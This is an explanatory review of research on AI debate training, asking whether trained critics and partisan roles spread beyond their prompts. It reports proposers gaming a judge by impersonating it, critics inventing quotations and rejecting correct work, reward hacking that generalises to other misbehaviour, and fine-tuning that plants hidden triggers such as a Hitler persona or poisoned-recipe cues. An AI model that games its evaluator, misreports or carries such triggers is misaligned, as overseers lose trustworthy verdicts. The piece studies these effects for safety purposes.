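The ratings are a limited measure of partisanship because a Republican agent might privately rate climate change as more serious and still argue against every policy to address it. Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that agents' survey answers may not match their behaviour in conversation, and they didn't count concessions.

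#### Moving the default

They then changed the model's default views. They asked a Republican agent based on Mistral 7B, a small open model, 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. The original agents then debated again with the same prompts. All three, including the Democrat, shifted towards Republican positions.

The third agent showed the effect most clearly, since it had no political role. Its rating of racism as a problem at the end of the debate was 8.4 before training. After training it was between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many weights the researchers allowed to change. A further round of preference training brought it down to 0.4, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 59 to 57.

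According to the paper, prompts have "temporary effects", whereas fine-tuning lets an agent hold a viewpoint consistently. The experiment shows that training can produce one-sided opinions that survive without a role prompt, but the training examples always favoured one party. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters on both answers to every question, so a debater with a lasting preference for one answer would have lost votes whenever the prompt assigned it the other.

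### Pushback with and without reasons

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) presents SYCON Bench, which puts more direct pressure on a model to give up its assigned side. The model receives an argument to defend on a public debate topic, and a simulated user disagrees for five turns. The benchmark records when the model first abandons its stance and how often it changes sides.

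However, the user only repeats the same general disagreement and never gives a reason. As *FIGS* (2026) points out, this means the benchmark can't distinguish a model that resists empty pressure from one that would also ignore a good argument. The difference matters for a debater because keeping to an assigned side is partisan after a decisive objection, but may only be good sense if the other party has just said "I don't agree".

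A single score for resistance to pressure would be misleading. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that models' rankings under an opposing opinion were almost unrelated to their rankings under a bare challenge. An assigned side may give a model some protection. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models with no assigned side faced five turns of pressure from a user with a firm opinion, and only 31.5% of conversations ended with the verdict they had started with. Nobody ran the same conversations with assigned sides, so the size of any protection is unknown.

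### Telling a model to drop its role

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) directly compared prompted and trained roles in small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It used 11 personas, including a sarcastic assistant, a sycophantic one and a malicious one that gives harmful advice.

For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answered questions with these statements in its prompt, and the smaller model they were training answered without them. The researchers then used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers, so that it would show the persona without being prompted to. The smaller model then wrote reflections on its character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 12,000 of these texts.

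To test the personas, the researchers added instructions to 500 ordinary requests. They tried eight instructions, including one to ignore any role-play and respond in a way that "feels true to your real identity". A separate classifier then predicted the persona from each reply.

Prompted personas often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average. A third method, activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state while it writes, worked well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen.

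This is good evidence that a trained role can outlast an instruction that ends a prompted one, but weaker evidence that the trained models resisted the instruction. A model that has learned sarcasm as its normal manner follows an instruction to be its real self by staying sarcastic, while a prompted model follows it by dropping the sarcasm. A fairer test of obedience would use an instruction that names the behaviour, such as "stop being sarcastic" or, for a critic, "stop looking for faults and tell me whether this is right".

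When training their personas, Maiya and colleagues removed the role instruction from the model's input so that the behaviour would become its default. Debate training keeps the instruction throughout, and this difference probably matters more than the one between sarcasm and partisanship. The persona results therefore show what training can do when developers want a role to last without a prompt, but not what happens when the prompt is always there.

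A model may also drop a role when the role prompt is removed in the middle of a conversation. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent called Paul that lost its system-level set-up but kept its earlier conversation. After an ordinary greeting, it referred to Paul as somebody else. A prompted debater that lost its instructions might similarly start to discuss its own speeches as if someone else had given them.

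### How a role prompt limits what spreads

Training under an instruction can change what a model does without that instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sketches a simple model of this. Suppose that training with an instruction $s$ in the prompt changes how strongly the model shows some trait. A fraction $k$ of the change carries over to prompts without $s$:

$$\Delta_{\text{without }s}=k\,\Delta_{\text{with }s}$$

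If $k=1$, the change is the same everywhere. If $k=0$, it appears only when the instruction does.

What the instruction asks for matters because it determines how much training has to change the model. If a prompt asks for bad behaviour and already gets most of it, training changes little, so little can spread to other settings. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards.

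Applied to critics, the idea implies that DeepMind's honest prompt, which the reward overrode, could have produced a critic more likely to object elsewhere than the prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution. As an invented example, suppose that training always ends with a critic that objects to 90% of correct solutions when it has its role prompt, and that $k$, the share of the trained change that carries over, is 0.25. If the prompt asks for attacks and the untrained model already objects to 70%, training adds 20 percentage points, of which 5 carry over. If the prompt asks for honesty and the untrained model objects to only 10%, training adds 80 points, of which 20 carry over. $k$ might differ between the two prompts, but the prediction would be easy to test.

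#### Triggers that developers don't expect

Experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) suggest that how far a trained behaviour carries over to a new prompt depends on how closely that prompt resembles the ones used in training. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

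In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers, and then asked it unrelated open questions. With the same prompt present, 21.6% of its replies were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training a model on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. After GPT-4.1 was trained this way, the researchers saw no misaligned replies when the prompt asked for right answers instead.

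Other triggers were less predictable. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that fitted Hitler's biography, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained copies rarely or never said they were Hitler without a system prompt, but they nearly always did with the training prompt. Many also did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of its words with the training prompt.

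A developer who wanted to make a trained critic less adversarial might make the same mistake by prompting it with "You are a critic. Do not attack correct solutions." This resembles the prompt under which DeepMind's critic learned to attack them. A differently worded request, or one that never mentions critics, might work better.

#### Does rewarded behaviour spread in the same way?

Those experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't establish what happens after training with a reward. Dubiński and colleagues also discuss Anthropic's work on reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic's models learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning and then misbehaved on other tasks. Using inoculation prompts in training reduced this misbehavior by 75% to 90% when the models were tested without them.

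Other researchers have seen much less spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to exploit rewards in particular contexts. It sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar contexts but didn't become more broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom ran reward-hacking experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. Misalignment rates were so low and margins of error so wide that one of them said it was hard to conclude much about the effect of instructions during training.

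How far a behaviour spreads may also depend on what it suggests about whoever does it. Dubiński and colleagues think that inoculation works less well when a model already associates the behaviour with bad character. Nitpicking a proof is annoying but not wicked, so a critic trained to do it will probably not start giving dangerous medical advice. It is more likely to start nitpicking in code reviews or feedback on essays. Alternatively, the critic may have learned only to seek votes when a judge is about to decide, in which case it could seem reasonable whenever there was no judge.

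### One set of weights, two roles

In the shared-weights set-up of Kenton and colleagues, roughly half of each training batch went to each role. Casting doubt on a solution raises the reward on a critic's turn but would lose votes on a proposer's turn. Training should therefore favour an update that makes the model doubtful only after the critic's prompt over one that makes it doubtful everywhere, since the latter would also lower the reward on proposer turns.

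A critic with its own weights would lack this pressure. It would see the critic's prompt in every training example and never have to behave differently without it, so training would do little to stop it from objecting when the prompt is absent. Separate weights would also keep the two roles from interfering with each other's learning, which Kenton and colleagues list as a possible drawback of sharing weights. But the critic might be harder to reuse for other tasks.

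A model that uses the same weights for different roles may respond to cues other than the written role. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 80% ordinary recipes and 20% fish recipes that contained poison. The model answered general questions normally, including one from somebody bored on a road trip, but when the person was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. It had learned to separate the two kinds of behaviour, but the cue for misaligned answers was broader than fish recipes.

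The cue for a trained critic could be just as broad, because its input always contains a problem and someone else's solution as well as the role prompt. When a student pastes in homework and asks whether it is right, the input has most of these elements even if the student never calls the model a critic, unlike a question about holiday plans, which has none.

### Testing a trained critic outside its game

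Kenton and colleagues changed the problem or the opponent, but the critic kept the same role in the same game, and when Arnesen and colleagues changed the judge, their debaters still had a side to argue.

A direct test would compare four versions of one model: the original, one trained in both roles, one trained only as a critic, and one given the same amount of training with a reward for classifying solutions correctly. The last controls for the general effects of further training. Each version would assess correct and incorrect work under several prompts, including the training prompt, a paraphrase, an instruction to confirm correct work, and a neutral question such as "Is this right?" The work would include mathematics like the training problems, code, factual answers and essays that experts had already marked.

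The main result would be how often each version objects to correct work. Suppose training raises this rate from 20% to 80% with the critic's prompt and from 5% to 17% with the neutral question. The carry-over is then 12 points out of 60, or $k=0.2$. The researchers would also need to count missed errors, because a model that got better at finding real faults might object more often to everything. Asking each version to solve the problem first, in a separate conversation, would help show whether its objections were sincere.

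Some of the objections should then get a reply. Half of the replies would refute the objection, and the other half would only express disagreement. A partisan critic would keep objecting after both kinds of reply, while a sycophantic one would withdraw after both. Running the same test on the original model, with only a prompt telling it to oppose, would show whether training had made the model less likely to abandon the role in response to replies.

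The experiment could be of moderate size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unfounded objections from 5% to 10% at the usual significance level, each version would have to assess about 430 pieces of correct work. Several training runs would also be needed, because the random seed alone can change the result. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of a model to be Hitler, varying only the seed. When given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be him and others did so up to 90% of the time.

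## Does a trained opponent help a judge more than a prompted one?

A trained critic that objects too readily in other settings may still be worth having if it works better in debates. What counts as better depends on the developer's purpose. One developer may want the judge to reach more correct verdicts, while another may use those verdicts as a reward and care mainly about whether the proposer solves more problems after training. Anyone who plans to read the critiques will also want them to be true.

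An improvement in one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others. In one test, Kenton and colleagues told both the proposer and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic lied often and the judge made more mistakes than with ordinary players, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem. The proposer learns from how many more votes a right solution wins than a wrong one, and the total number of votes matters much less. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and compare two invented judges:

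| | Accepts right solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Advantage of being right | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 80% |
| Harsh judge | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 50% |

The harsh judge is no more accurate than chance, but it gives the proposer the same incentive to be right as the first judge does. A critic could make the first judge equally harsh by persuading it to reject both right and wrong answers more often, and the proposer might keep improving.

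### Untrained critics that were free to agree

Elasky and colleagues studied the judge's verdicts without training any models. A proposer attempted either a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, both models argued, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions that the proposer defended without a critic.

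The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. Let $TP$ and $FP$ be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $TN$ and $FN$ the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. Then

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac12\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}+\frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

Macro-F1 penalises a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of 43%.

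The last column of the table below gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, first without a critic and then with one. Claude Opus assessed this by reading transcripts.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Verdicts with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99%, then 98% |
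| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, then 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, then 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, not significant | 82%, then 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant | 67%, then 53% |

The three clear gains were about 7 to 11 points in plain accuracy. They came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which would be useful in training because accepting a wrong solution rewards bad work. In the other two pairings, the experiment could have missed gains of less than three to five points.

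Part of the first gain came from the judge's prompt, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test of the solution. Without a critic, these instructions led the Qwen judge to reject correct solutions. A simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7.3 points. When the researchers kept the original prompt but used the debaters' model as the judge, the gain was only 3.3 points. In both cases, the gain shrank because the judge's performance without a critic improved greatly, while its performance with one stayed about the same.

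#### When is a critic useful?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and less than a point better in the smaller Qwen pairing.

A judge can receive a good critique and still decide wrongly. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge then produced a table that wrongly showed the program as having a special rule for 0, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

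Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The researchers acknowledge that the successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain the whole pattern.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's opening position agreed with judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique was therefore enough for labelling solutions, although Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful during training.

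Without a reward for objecting, the critics were mainly too lenient, judging by their own verdicts. They endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions. In four pairings they objected to between 1% and 5% of the correct solutions, while the smaller Qwen critic objected to 16%. The critics trained to win votes, by contrast, objected too much.

Even an unrewarded critic could be stubborn. One Qwen critic worked through a correct program by hand, skipped a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same faulty reasoning. The critic may have failed to understand the correction, although its reply looks partisan.

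### Selecting the most damaging critique

The proposers in those debates had not been optimised to win. Arcadia Alignment examined how a proposer's accuracy changes when its solutions compete for the judge's approval, and whether optimising the critic too helps. Its main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The 28 difficult questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Generating all the arguments for one question cost about $500, which helps explain why there were so few.

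The method is nested best-of-N, in which the selection of a solution takes account of a separate selection among critiques. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. Let $J(s,c)$ be the probability that the judge accepts solution $s$ after reading critique $c$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ critiques of a solution and keep the one that leaves the judge least convinced.
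2. Average the result over all possible draws to get the solution's score, $V_m(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(J(s,c_1),\dots,J(s,c_m)\big)\right]$.
3. Draw $n$ solutions and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Measure how often the solution kept in this way is actually right.

When $m=1$, the critic is only prompted, and raising $m$ to 10 optimises it against the proposer. Raising $n$ does the same for the proposer. The experimenter can therefore strengthen either player separately, which is difficult in ordinary training.

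Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made the proposer less accurate on the programming questions, even though it won more often. A prompted critic prevented this drop in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made essentially no further difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. A second set of 30 randomly chosen questions gave a similar result.

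Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs, where the proposer gained more from extra thinking space than from debate.

#### Why a stronger critic may not help

Selecting harsher critiques can help or hurt the judge, depending on which solution is correct. In an invented example, solution A has four possible critiques. The judge accepts A with probability 0.9 after reading any of the first three and 0.1 after reading the fourth. It accepts solution B with probability 0.6 whichever critique it reads. If each solution's score is its average probability of acceptance, an ordinary critic that picks critiques at random gives A 0.70 and B 0.60, so A wins. If the critic instead draws two critiques independently and keeps the more damaging one, A's score falls to 0.55 and B wins.

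The stronger critic improves the choice if the fourth critique describes a real bug in A, but makes it worse if A is correct and the critique is a convincing falsehood. Over many questions, these two effects can cancel out.

Arcadia Alignment found that optimising the critic helped on five programming questions, where the strongest critiques included a specific input that broke the program, but hurt on another question, where even the strongest critiques included no such input.

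One of the published critiques also shows that a winning argument can contain a false claim. The program had to calculate the average number of moves a random walk needs to visit every point, starting from the centre of several equal branches. A weak critique tried several inputs, found that the program's formula seemed to work, and called each match accidental. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The strong critique used two branches of length one, where the program's answer is 6, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

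The program does fail on that input, and the judge reached the right verdict, but the critique it relied on got the arithmetic wrong. The critique gave the correct answer as 4. It is 5, because the first move reaches one of the two outer points and reaching the other takes four more moves on average.

#### Limits of the null result

Optimisation added almost nothing, but the result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The estimates became noisier as selection concentrated on fewer critiques, and Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have settled whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

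The critics were also handicapped because the researchers, to save money, turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning. A critic therefore had to search for faults while writing to the judge. It would often claim a flaw, find that the solution was fine on that point, and move on to another, even though its prompt forbade it to concede. By the time it found a real error, the judge had good reason to distrust it. With private reasoning, the critics could have discarded false objections before the judge saw them, and the critiques available for selection might then have been better.

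The study's "prompted critic" condition scored each solution by averaging the judge's reactions to many critiques. According to a follow-up comment on the study, this averaging had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critique had very little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. The study therefore shows that averaging over many critiques from a prompted model can be very useful. A single critique from the same model would give a less reliable score.

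### Training the critic and proposer together

Kenton and colleagues provide the main evidence on training both players. They compared debate with training on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training on the correct answers, which served as an approximate upper limit. The proposer's best accuracy on unseen problems was:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
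| Judge's votes after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and the last, but the absolute gain was only about two points. The stated 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge.

They consider the judge's stability more important than the higher peak. Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of Bob, the critic's name in their prompts. In one published solution, it gave a wrong answer and wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although there was no critic. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to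 500 and became more superficial.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let $q$ be the share of solutions that are right and $v$ the share that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right solutions and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the coefficient equals

$$(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{v(1-v)}}$$

The judge's score is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Without a critic, this score fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy eventually fell too. With debate, the score remained stable for much longer and the proposer kept most of its gains. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so doesn't know when to stop training.

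Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate used without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's role. The researchers don't describe a run without a critic at the lower rate. But slower learning would not easily explain the higher peak, and the players' results against each other had roughly settled by 40% of the way through training. The proposer also showed none of the impersonation late in debate training.

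#### A weaker judge needed another turn

With the weakened judge, verdicts stayed steadiest in debate with a rebuttal, followed by debate without one, then training without a critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it nearly matched the accuracy reached under the normal judge with only a critique. Adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' results for untrained debaters.

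The weak judge's critic was also the one that routinely invented quotations. Its debates still produced a better proposer than having no critic, so the rebuttal seems to have limited the harm from the invented quotations without making the critic honest.

#### The missing comparison with a prompted critic

All these results compare a trained critic with no critic. The most relevant comparison here is with a critic whose weights stay fixed while the proposer trains against it. Kenton and colleagues tried this only in preliminary experiments, with frozen critics accessed through an API. These runs did about as well as training without a critic, or worse, and the researchers conclude that training the proposer and critic together is essential.

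That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The paper gives no figures for these runs, and it doesn't identify the frozen models or describe their prompts. A frozen critic could have failed because it was too weak, too agreeable or too verbose, rather than because it was frozen.

The debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained made the judge more accurate, but the baseline was a model fine-tuned on debate speeches rather than one that was only prompted.

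### A better proposer and a worse judge

The team that trained the Qwen critic to attack every solution measured the same outcomes and got mixed results. The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the weaker Llama judge, both versions of the debate produced accuracy between the levels reached by training without a critic and by training on correct answers, as the team had expected. With the stronger Qwen judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge was almost perfect from the start and a critic could add little.

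Meanwhile, the judges got worse because they rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer game with the Llama judge, its verdicts' agreement with the correct answers fell sharply after about 50 training steps.

This is close to the invented comparison between the lenient and harsh judges. The team's training method also subtracted the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem, so a proposer could benefit from a correct solution even when the judge would probably reject it. But if the critic persuaded the judge to reject every solution, all attempts would earn the same reward and the proposer would learn nothing.

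A developer might accept this result if they planned to discard the critic and judge after training, but not if they wanted to use the judge's verdicts to decide which answers to trust.

### Why do the results disagree?

#### The steady judge and the failing judge

Kenton and colleagues think their results differ from the Qwen results because the problems given to the Qwen model were too easy for it. This is plausible but untested, since neither team varied the difficulty while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed.

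The evidence that word limits matter is stronger, because Kenton and colleagues found that their critic won almost every debate without such limits. The Qwen debaters had looser limits, which may have given the Qwen critic a similar advantage. But the judges also differed in ability, and the critic spoke last in the longer Qwen game.

#### The prompted critic that worked and the frozen critic that failed

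The second disagreement is harder to resolve. A prompted critic provided nearly all the benefit in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, but a frozen critic provided none in DeepMind's preliminary runs.

The amount of optimisation could explain this. Selecting among 20 solutions seldom turns up a trick that the proposer almost never uses, but repeated training could make the trick common, and a frozen critic would never adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that optimising the critic may help only once the proposer has learned to exploit the prompted one. No experiment has yet shown a proposer learning to exploit a prompted critic and a trained critic then catching the exploit.

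Averaging may also have contributed, though this too is a conjecture. A proposer selected on its average score against 50 critiques gains little when one critique happens to miss a flaw. If the frozen critics wrote only one critique per solution, as would be normal in DeepMind's training, the proposer's rewards would have been much noisier. But training averages over many examples, so noise alone would more likely slow the proposer's progress than prevent it.

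The prompts may have mattered too. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, whereas DeepMind's default prompt told the critic to confirm solutions it thought were right, which it often did early in training. An untrained critic that endorses a persuasive mistake leaves the judge worse off than no critic would. If the frozen critics used the default prompt, a more adversarial instruction might have made them useful to the judge without any training.

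Another possibility is that the trained critic helped because it was better at mathematics, not because it was trying to win. At the start of training, the DeepMind model solved slightly fewer problems than the judge did. By the first condition of Elasky and colleagues, a critic at that level would probably have had little to offer. Training as the proposer then made the model much better at mathematics, and the critic could use that skill because both roles shared the same weights.

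If this is right, developers could get much of the benefit without rewarding the critic for winning. They could train only the proposer's turns and regularly give the critic a copy of the improved weights, along with a prompt to look for errors. This critic would keep up with the proposer in skill but would not be rewarded for nitpicking or inventing quotations. If it protected the judge as well as DeepMind's trained critic did, the case for training models to oppose would be much weaker. If the proposer still learned to exploit it, the reward for opposition would be necessary, and developers would have to accept some of the dishonesty that comes with it.
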